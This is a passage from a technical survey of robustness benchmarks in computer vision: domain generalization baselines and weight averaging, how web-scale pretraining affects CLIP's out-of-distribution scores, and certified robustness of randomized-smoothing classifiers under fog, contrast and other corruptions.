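Small differences are also hard to separate from noise. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares published accuracies on Terra Incognita with new runs of the same methods. ERM's accuracy was 46.1% as published and 49.0% in the new run. For IB-ERM, which adds a penalty on the information in the features, it was 56.4% and 50.3%. IB-ERM's lead therefore shrinks from 10.3 points to 1.3, only slightly more than the combined standard error of 1.1. Copying old baselines hides such changes. *Robust Domain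 Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, takes its ERM accuracy on PACS, 85.5%, from DomainBed.

The benchmarks may also have too few training domains for a method to learn which features are stable. Suppose images contain 100 incidental features, and in each domain every feature is equally likely to go with either of two classes. On average, 25 of them would favour the same class in all three training domains of a dataset like PACS. With ten training domains, the average would be 0.2.

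The intensive-care data provide some support for this. In another test, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues added noise correlated with the outcome to each patient's recorded weight. Making the strength of the correlation vary more between training regions raised ERM's score from 0.388 to 0.556. It helped RVP, a close relative of VREx, more, raising its score from 0.418 to 0.655. The number of regions stayed at three, so how much the domains differ may matter as much as how many there are.

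If large gains and losses were cancelling out in DomainBed's averages, the results for individual datasets should show them. OoD-Bench found few clear gains outside Colored MNIST, so averaging over different kinds of shift explains less of DomainBed's results than it might first seem to. A single dataset can also determine which method has the higher average. Over all seven OoD-Bench datasets, IRM averages 71.4% and ERM 67.3%, but without Colored MNIST the figures are 73.3% and 73.6%.

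More basically, ERM may already be close to the right objective when one labelling rule suits every domain, as Zhu and colleagues argue for the standard vision benchmarks. The remaining errors would then come from unfamiliar images and unstable training, which a penalty on differences between domains does little to correct. The success of weight averaging fits this account.

### Methods that do beat it

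*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) kept the ERM objective and changed only how the final weights are chosen. A normal training run updates the weights thousands of times and keeps one version. SWAD averages the versions from every step between the point where the validation loss stops falling and the point where it clearly begins to rise. The result is a single network that classifies an image as quickly as a normally trained one.

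| | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (DomainBed's figures) | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| CORAL with SWAD | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 67.3 |

SWAD beat ERM on all five datasets. Its 3.9-point lead on Terra Incognita would shrink to 1.0 against the newer ERM figure of 49.0%, but its 5.6-point lead on DomainNet is too large to be noise. Replacing ERM's objective with CORAL's added 0.4 points when both used weight averaging, compared with 1.3 points on the same datasets in DomainBed.

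Cha and colleagues attribute the gains to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. On PACS, they found that SWAD's solutions were flatter than ERM's. They also prove that the loss on a new domain is less than the sum of the worst training loss near the chosen weights, half the average divergence between the training and test domains, and a term for sample size. When the domains share no images, as in PACS, the divergence term equals 1, which is the highest possible loss in the theorem. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for PACS, and the case for SWAD rests on its experiments.

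Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, offer a different explanation. They note that sharpness-aware minimisation, which optimises flatness directly, does less well than weight averaging on new domains. They show that averaging the weights of M similar networks has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions, and that the expected squared error is then approximately:

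bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M

Bias is the error the networks share, variance measures how much their predictions differ from run to run, and covariance measures how far their deviations agree. Averaging reduces the variance but does not change the bias. Suppose that under diversity shift the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.10 and the covariance 0.04. One network then has an error of 0.14, and an average of 20 has an error of 0.083. If the figures under correlation shift are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.008, averaging 20 networks reduces the error only from 0.32 to 0.31, because all the networks have learned the same misleading feature.

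Ramé and colleagues prove that variance rises as the test images become less like the training images, although the proof assumes very wide networks and training images with little similarity to each other. In line with the formula, they report that weight averaging fails on Colored MNIST. Their own method, DiWA, averages networks from separate runs, which make less similar errors than versions from a single run. The runs must start from the same pretrained weights and use moderately different hyperparameters. They report that DiWA achieves the best results to date on all the real-world DomainBed datasets. DiWA needs many training runs, but it can use those from a hyperparameter search, where normally all but one are discarded.

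*ERM++* (2023) is plain training with more careful tuning. It follows DomainBed's procedure and keeps default settings such as the batch size and learning rate, but adds components to the training. Methods such as SWAD do better when they build on ERM++ than on the older ERM. Zhu and colleagues quote the paper's claim that ERM++ beats all recent methods on DomainBed. A new method that beats only the 2020 baseline may therefore be no better than well-tuned plain training.

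Last-layer retraining, the subject of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), targets correlation shift, where weight averaging does not help. The developer trains a network with ERM, freezes its features, and refits only the final layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group. On the coloured digits, colour would match the label half the time in such a set, so it would not help the new layer predict the label. The approach works only if the network learned the useful feature along with the spurious one during plain training.

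Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. The method also uses information that ERM lacks, since someone must know the spurious feature and label it in the balanced set. A fair baseline would give ERM the same images and group labels.

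| Approach | What it changes | Extra information needed | Is it simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Starting weights | Another dataset | Yes, with published weights |
| Standard augmentation | Training images | None, though the choice of alterations matters | Yes |
| CycleGAN augmentation | Training images | Labels for the nuisance attribute | No, it needs a generative model |
| SWAD | Final weights, averaged over one run | None | Yes |
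| DiWA | Final weights, averaged over many runs | None | Yes, but it takes many runs |
| ERM++ | Details of plain training | None | Mostly |
| Last-layer retraining | Final layer | Group labels for a small balanced set | Yes, once the labels exist |

Researchers still propose new objectives. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports that DCCL, a method that learns by contrasting pairs of images, substantially outperforms all its baselines on PACS and Office-Home. Like SWAD, RSC and SagNet, DCCL does not use domain labels. If several of the stronger methods work well without domain labels, the labels may be less useful than much of the field has assumed.

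Results from outside vision also suggest caution about the newer baselines. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, which uses motion data and random starting weights, found no objective significantly better than ERM overall in either of its two settings. ERM++ came closest in the harder comparison, with a non-significant average lead of 0.8 points, but it beat ERM in only 52.9% of runs. Its larger gains on images may depend partly on good pretrained weights.

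Anyone proposing a new objective for images should therefore compare it with a pretrained network that uses suitable augmentation, current tuning and weight averaging, and should apply the same additions to the new method. If the test involves a known spurious feature, the comparison should also include last-layer retraining, and every method should have access to the same group labels.

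## Testing models pretrained on web-scale data

In most of the comparisons so far, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which is nearly all photographs, so sketches were a new style to them. Many newer networks are instead pretrained on hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web, including sketches, cartoons, blurred pictures and sometimes the test images themselves. If one of these networks scores well on PACS or ImageNet-R, it may have learned to generalise, or its pretraining data may have covered the test domain.

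The best-studied case is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. It has an image network and a text network, trained on captioned pictures so that each picture's features match those of its caption. To classify a picture, a user compares its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. They can study how the training data affects the results by training their own CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images.

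### Searching for copies and close matches

The simplest check is to look for the test images in the pretraining data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used a pretrained CLIP model to turn every image into a list of features, then looked for training images whose features were almost identical to those of a test image. These are the shares of test images with at least one such near-duplicate:

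| Test set | In LAION-400M | In ImageNet's training set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes) | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet's validation set | 0.14% | 2.67% |

The copies cannot explain much of CLIP's accuracy on sketches. CLIP correctly classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches and 35% of those with no similar image in the training data. Even if duplication caused that whole 34-point difference, it would add only about one point to the overall accuracy, because 3.1% of the sketches were duplicated.

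Images can also help without being copies, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed close matches too:

1. Take LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without internal duplicates, and add ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains, and test it.

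Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch took 8.3 million images out of CLIP's training set and lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. A classifier trained only on ImageNet and as accurate as the pruned CLIP model on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage. However, similarity was itself measured with a CLIP model, so any matches it missed stayed in the training set.

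### Removing a whole style

This pruning left many drawings in the dataset, since a sketch of a cat would remain unless it was especially close to a test sketch. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that after pruning for six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. They use "rendition" for sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with simplified textures.

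They aimed to remove the style entirely. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to tell these apart. They kept only the images that a classifier assigned to one style with enough confidence that 98% of such assignments were correct on validation data. This left 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions.

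They trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on test sets that they had cleaned in the same way:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
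| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The training set size, network and training method were the same, so the difference comes from the style of the images. More photographs alone would probably not close the gap, because the proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. However, nobody has repeated the experiment with billions of images, and the CLIP model was fairly small.

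This result is compatible with the 2023 results, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present it as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. CLIP needs to have seen sketches of something, but they don't have to closely resemble the test sketch. Learning what dogs look like from photographs, and how drawings work from sketches of other things, is a useful kind of generalisation, but it is weaker than the ability PACS was designed to test, which is recognising a dog in a style the network has not seen in training.

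The same classifiers showed that the older benchmarks mix styles more than their names suggest. At least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, or about 5,000, are renditions, so even an ImageNet-pretrained network has been trained on some. In ImageNet-R and several DomainNet domains, at least 5% of the images belong to the opposite style. On the original test sets, rather than the cleaned ones, the CLIP model trained only on photographs appeared to reach 22.0% on renditions. Anyone who filters the training data should therefore filter the test data too.

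### Distortions that are rare on the web

Testers cannot retrain a commercial model whose training data is secret, and retraining CLIP takes several days on a machine with four or eight data-centre GPUs. They can instead create images that are unlikely to appear in any web collection. ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark for distorted images, no longer serves this purpose because its noise, blur and compression artefacts are common online. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six stranger distortions for *LAION-C*.

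LAION-C has 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", with 273 ImageNet validation images in each. Every image appears with each distortion at five strengths, giving 131,040 test images. In the table, "best model" means the best of the 18 models with published scores for each distortion. The last column gives the accuracy of a large CLIP-based network after Li and colleagues trained it on 336,000 images with these distortions.

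| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model | Network trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
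| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other pictures | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 67.4% |

The last column shows that most of the images still contain enough information to classify them. Before this training, the same network averaged 57% across the six distortions, so it could have generalised much better.

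EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score of any model, at 67.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%, and guessing would give 6.25%. Two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Human participants averaged 47.0%, but they saw each image for only 2.5 seconds. Each person also saw only two of the six distortions, so the published "best human" average of 55.2% combines the best scores of different people.

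Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. They easily found LAION images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions, models do worse on LAION-C, and LAION-C's images differ more from LAION in their features. They measured this difference with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of image features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

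This evidence does not prove that the distortions were absent from training. Photo mosaics and deliberately glitched pictures exist online, and a very strong blur would also be difficult and increase the distance. The 98.6% accuracy on the checkerboard suggests that current networks have little difficulty with this distortion, at least.

At the highest strength, the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models classify these images from the visible parts of the background, which could also explain their high accuracy. A model could therefore improve its LAION-C score by relying on backgrounds, but this would lower its score on a test that breaks the correlation between objects and backgrounds.

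### CLIP and backgrounds

Animals remain linked to their habitats even when the pretraining data includes sketches, since camels are usually in deserts in web photographs too. Waterbirds, a test that shows birds against either water or land, gave an early sign that CLIP had learned such links. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

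In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photographs. Its "common" group shows animals in their usual surroundings, and its "counter" group shows the same kinds of animal in unusual but plausible settings, such as polar bears on grass. The difference in accuracy between the groups is meant to measure reliance on the background. CLIP models trained on either LAION or OpenAI's data were notably less accurate on the counter group.

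Wang and colleagues also claimed, more surprisingly, that classifiers trained only on ImageNet were affected less. The project page, which still has the earlier title *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes ImageNet models as more robust than CLIP. In the published abstract, they say that these spurious features have limited influence on ImageNet models, and that larger CLIP models and better pretraining data help.

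That comparison may be unfair to CLIP because of how the researchers chose the groups. According to *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a set of personal notes on the paper, the common group contains backgrounds on which CLIP is correct, and the counter group contains ones on which it is likely to fail. Choosing backgrounds this way can create a gap by itself. Suppose a CLIP model is 80% accurate on an animal against each of ten backgrounds and is tested on 64 photographs per background. The measured accuracies will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the highest and lowest will differ by about 15 points on average. A second model with unrelated errors would show no average gap between those two backgrounds.

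CounterAnimal's gap is unlikely to be pure chance, because it appears in CLIP models with different architectures and training data. But those models may share weaknesses that ImageNet classifiers lack, and selecting images by CLIP's errors would exaggerate those weaknesses. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, since its images were chosen because an ImageNet-trained classifier got them wrong. A fairer comparison would use new photographs selected without using any model.

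Another way to study the role of the background is to remove it. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut the objects out of each picture, so that CLIP could classify them without their surroundings. This improved accuracy on all their datasets with misleading backgrounds, including CounterAnimal. One of their ways of removing the background also crops the picture and enlarges the object, so removing the background may not account for the whole gain. One version of the method uses the correct label to decide which object to classify, so its accuracy depends on perfect selection, which a user would not have.

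*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal mainly to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species, rather than to the background. For example, an animal in an unusual place may be further from the camera. The paper also introduces COVAR, a synthetic benchmark that varies these factors for each kind of object, and uses it to test 18 versions of CLIP.

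Waterbirds is less open to this objection, because the birds on both backgrounds come from the same set of cut-out pictures. CLIP's loss of 18 points on Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that it uses the background. It is less certain how much this matters in natural photographs, or whether CLIP relies on the background more than other networks do. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether models could tell real examples of a class from images that merely contained something associated with it. CLIP did better than ordinary linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse on ambiguous names, such as "crane", and on pictures with misleading text.

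### OODBench for vision-language models

OODBench, which is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' OoD-Bench, tests models that take an image and a question and reply in words. Lin and colleagues could not inspect the training data of most of these models, so they used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to look for difficult images. Both score how well an image matches a piece of text.

The pictures come from four datasets with labelled objects: COCO and LVIS, which show everyday scenes, and nuScenes and Cityscapes, which show street scenes. CLIP and BLIP-2 each scored every picture against the names of its objects, and flagged a picture–object pair if the score was below 0.05 or a wrong name scored higher. Pairs flagged by both models became the hard set, those flagged by only one became the simple set, and those flagged by neither became the ordinary set. Lin and colleagues checked a sample by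 hand and kept about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 18,000 of them hard.

For each pair, they asked whether the image contains the object and whether it does not, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Hard | Fall from ordinary to hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 28.0 |
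| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 24.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% | 31.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 26.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 21.7 |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 26.8 |

All ten models did much worse on the hard set, although Qwen2.5-VL did better on it than on the simple set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary set to 78.1%.

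Some of the errors are inconsistent answers. On the hard set, LLaVA-NeXT correctly answered 41.5% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and about 85% of those whose answer is "no" (the second figure is calculated from its overall accuracy). If every object is in its picture, as the selection method implies, the model answered "no" to both questions for at least 43% of the pairs. Its low score therefore comes partly from trouble handling questions, as well as trouble recognising objects.

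The selection method raises a concern similar to the one about CounterAnimal. Some of the tested models use a version of CLIP as their image network, so they may make the same mistakes as the model that chose the images. Lin and colleagues tested this on COCO by replacing first one and then both of the selecting models:

| Models that selected the pairs | Qwen2-VL | InternVL2 | Gemini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
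| CLIP and BLIP-2 | 78.7% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| BLIP-2 and GroupViT | 79.9% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 73.7% |
| GroupViT and LiT | 80.2% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 75.9% |

Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, so the benchmark does not depend heavily on these two particular models. (The paper's text describes Qwen2-VL's small rise as a fall.) But all four selecting models match images with text, so the test cannot show how much using such models to choose the images lowers the scores.

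The number of models used to make the selection also affects the results. Most of the tested models were least accurate when two models made the selection, and more accurate with one, three or four. Lin and colleagues chose two, arguing that this comes closest to what is really out of distribution for the tested models. This argument is circular because their evidence is the low accuracy itself. Choosing two also makes the published drops in accuracy larger.

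The flagged pairs also may not be out of distribution. Lin and colleagues report that very few of them match anything in the training data of open models. But the ordinary and hard pairs come from the same four collections, and many hard objects are small, partly hidden or unimportant to the scene, so they might be difficult objects from a familiar distribution. COCO includes outlines of its objects, so a tester could compare hard and ordinary pairs with objects of similar size. If the fall mostly disappeared, size would be the main cause.

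OODBench is still useful for finding objects that a model is likely to miss, which matters for a self-driving car. But it does not measure how much accuracy a model will lose in a new city or with a new camera.

### What larger pretraining changes in a comparison

Web-scale pretraining has greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on sketches, paintings and other styles that are common online, mainly because the pretraining data include those styles. They are therefore no longer a diversity shift for these models. The LAION-C results suggest that large modern networks are also more robust to some distortions that were probably not in their training data. The cause is uncertain because the networks differ in size, architecture and training.

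Reliance on backgrounds appears more persistent. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models and better data reduce it, but that CLIP models with different architectures and training data still learn these spurious features. Newer vision-language models may well do better on OODBench's hard set than the ones it tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, but that set does not isolate spurious features.

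Comparisons of training methods that start from CLIP or a similar model should include the pretrained model's own zero-shot accuracy. Suppose such a model classifies 90% of the sketches in PACS correctly before any further training. Plain training on the other three domains lowers this to 84%, and a new method lowers it to 88%. The usual results table would show a gain of four points for the new method, although both methods made the model worse at classifying sketches and the new one only preserved more of the model's original ability.

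A stronger test would train with each method starting from two of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' CLIP models. One was trained only on photographs, and the other on the same number of images, including 13 million renditions. If the new method beats plain training only when starting from the second model, it probably helps by preserving knowledge of the style. If it also does better when starting from the first, that would be much better evidence that it helps with an unfamiliar style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said they would release their datasets and trained models, which would make this test affordable.

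For spurious features, the tester can use a dataset with known groups. *SwordBench* (2026) adapts CounterAnimal in this way, training on 90% of the common group, validating on the other 10% and testing on the uncommon group. Because the validation images have the usual backgrounds, validating on them favours models that rely on those backgrounds, as training-domain validation did on the coloured digits. Avoiding this requires some validation images with unusual backgrounds.

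## Corruption benchmarks for classifiers with certified robustness

An attacker can often make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels too little for a person to notice. New attacks have defeated many of the defences researchers have proposed. A certified classifier comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter its prediction, so new attacks within that limit can't succeed. But researchers usually test certified classifiers on images like their training images, so the results don't show how much of the guarantee remains when images contain fog, blur or sensor noise.

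### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier, such as an ordinary ResNet, into a certified one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the method applies to any network without modification because the certificate depends only on how often the base classifier chooses each class.

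Let pA be the probability that the base classifier returns the most common class for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within this distance of the original:

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

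The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the images that the base classifier labels A from those it labels B. If the image lies at distance d on A's side, a noisy copy stays on that side with probability pA = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Moving the image by less than d keeps it on A's side, where A still wins the vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that A also wins after any such move for every other base classifier with the same probabilities. One of the paper's ImageNet classifiers was provably accurate on 49% of images under any change shorter than 127/255 (about 0.5).

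A tester has to estimate pA, usually from 100,000 noisy copies, and uses a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. The tester usually also replaces pB with 1 − pA, its largest possible value, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58 if pA is 0.99 and 0.21 if pA is 0.80. In the second case, if the tester knew that the runner-up came up only 15% of the time, the full formula would give 0.23.

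These distances are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a change of length 0.58 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.01, or less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

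Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so developers usually train the base classifier on images with the same Gaussian noise. For smoothed classifiers, this Gaussian training is the counterpart of plain training (ERM). SmoothAdv adds adversarial examples to it, and MACER adds an objective that directly increases the certified radius.

### Certificates for corrupted images

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over a test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. If two correctly classified images have radii of 0.58 and 0.21 and a third image is misclassified, the ACR is (0.58 + 0.21 + 0)/3 = 0.26. The mean ACR (mACR) is the average of the ACRs over a set of corruptions.

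A certificate covers small changes to the image the classifier receives, so a certificate for a foggy photograph of a ship covers small changes to the foggy photograph. A certificate for the clear photograph would not normally extend to the foggy one, because the two are too far apart. For example, darkening every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, nearly five times a certified radius of 0.58.

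A certificate also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. If the base classifier returns "aeroplane" for 99% of the noisy copies of the foggy ship, the smoothed classifier certifies "aeroplane" with a radius of 0.58. The tester, who knows the label, counts this radius as zero, but a user would see only a confident prediction with a large radius. It would help to publish the average radius of the misclassified images too. If it were large, users would know not to treat the radius as a sign of correctness.

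### Dividing the corruptions by frequency

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the standard corruption suites, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, in 2019. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄ followed in 2021, each with ten corruptions that look different from the original 15. The corruptions do not change an image's label, so all these suites test covariate shift but not concept shift. A good score on them is no evidence that a classifier ignores misleading backgrounds.

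Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, divide this covariate shift further, by spatial frequency. A pattern has a low frequency if its brightness varies slowly across the image, as in a bank of fog, and a high frequency if it varies from pixel to pixel, as in sensor noise. They compared the frequency spectra of the 15 corruptions by eye and sorted them into three groups:

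| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| High frequency | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression |
| Middle frequency | Defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur, elastic distortion |
| Low frequency | Brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow |

They then certified smoothed networks on each group, using a ResNet-110 with σ = 0.25 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 for ImageNet. These are the ACRs after Gaussian training:

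| Dataset | Ordinary images | Mean over corruptions | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

Corruption reduced the ACR by 21% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 57% on ImageNet. The larger σ used for ImageNet may explain some of the difference between datasets. SmoothAdv and MACER had higher ACRs on the original CIFAR-10 images and still had higher mACRs on the corrupted ones, at 0.411 and 0.426, but they were weakest on the same corruptions. Under the most severe low-frequency corruptions, the ACR fell by as much as 54% from its value on uncorrupted images.

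### Fog and contrast

The low-frequency average conceals large differences between its five corruptions, again after Gaussian training:

| Test set | Brightness | Snow | Frost | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.439 | 0.394 | 0.347 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.419 | 0.148 | 0.170 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

Fog and reduced contrast do by far the most damage, leaving almost no certified robustness on ImageNet-C, where frost and snow also do serious harm. Brightness does the least harm of the five low-frequency corruptions, although it has the lowest frequency of all. It lowers the average certified radius (ACR) by 5% on CIFAR-10 and by 30% on ImageNet. Without fog and contrast, the low-frequency group would have a mean ACR of 0.393 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.246 on ImageNet-C, above the middle-frequency group on both.

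Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too difficult, because networks that resist corruption without a certificate still classify them accurately. But those networks do not have to handle the Gaussian noise that smoothing adds. Lowering the contrast shrinks the differences between pixels but not the noise, so an image at a quarter of its contrast with σ = 0.25 is as hard to recognise as one at full contrast with σ = 1.

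*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Gaussian training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy is 81.3% with σ = 0.25 and 51.5% with σ = 1, while the average certified radius (ACR) is 0.486 and 0.534 respectively. Reducing the contrast to a quarter also makes every distance between images a quarter as long, so the σ = 1 network, adapted to the low-contrast images, would have an ACR of 0.534/4 = 0.13 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.486 at full contrast and the same σ.

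Even a network trained specifically on low-contrast images would therefore lose most of its certified radius. Better training could recover only part of this loss, because it comes from measuring robustness by a fixed pixel distance. The published value of 0.137 for contrast averages five severities, so it is not directly comparable with 0.13, but it should not count as evidence of a training failure without a calculation like this one. Fog also lowers contrast, so the same problem probably affects it.

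The weakness on low-frequency corruptions also appears with a certification method that needs no smoothing noise. The version of the study published in 2022, *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, includes results for CROWN-IBP, which tracks how far a change to the image could alter the output of each layer. For a ResNet-18 and a perturbation size of 0.25, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was 39.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 24.9% on the low-frequency corruptions, a relative fall of 36%. With randomized smoothing, it fell by 34%, from 65.0% to 42.8%. Gaussian noise in training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the weakness.

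### The Fourier sensitivity map

There is better evidence about frequency from tests that add a pattern to the image without reducing its contrast. The Fourier sensitivity map does this for one frequency at a time:

1. Create a wave pattern that contains a single frequency and direction, and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply it by 4, give it a random sign, and add it to each test image. Treat the three colour channels independently.
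3. Certify the altered images and compute their ACR. Sun, Mehra and colleagues used 200 images for each pattern.
4. Plot the ACR as one cell of a map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges.

On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius (ACR) of models trained with Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv or MACER was always below 0.3 for perturbations at middle-to-low frequencies, and much higher at high frequencies. All the perturbation patterns have the same length, so their size cannot explain the difference.

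Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute these classifiers' vulnerability to low-frequency corruptions to the Gaussian noise used in training. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies and very little at high ones, while Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, so the noise obscures the fine detail in the training images but barely affects the broad shapes. A network trained on these images has to rely on the broad shapes, which makes it more vulnerable to slowly varying patterns that disturb them.

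### CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F

Real corruptions contain many frequencies at once, so Sun, Mehra and colleagues also built a suite that spreads each corruption around a chosen frequency. For a centre frequency f_c, the amplitude of the added pattern at frequency f is:

A(f) = P(f) / (|f − f_c| + 1)^α × a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2

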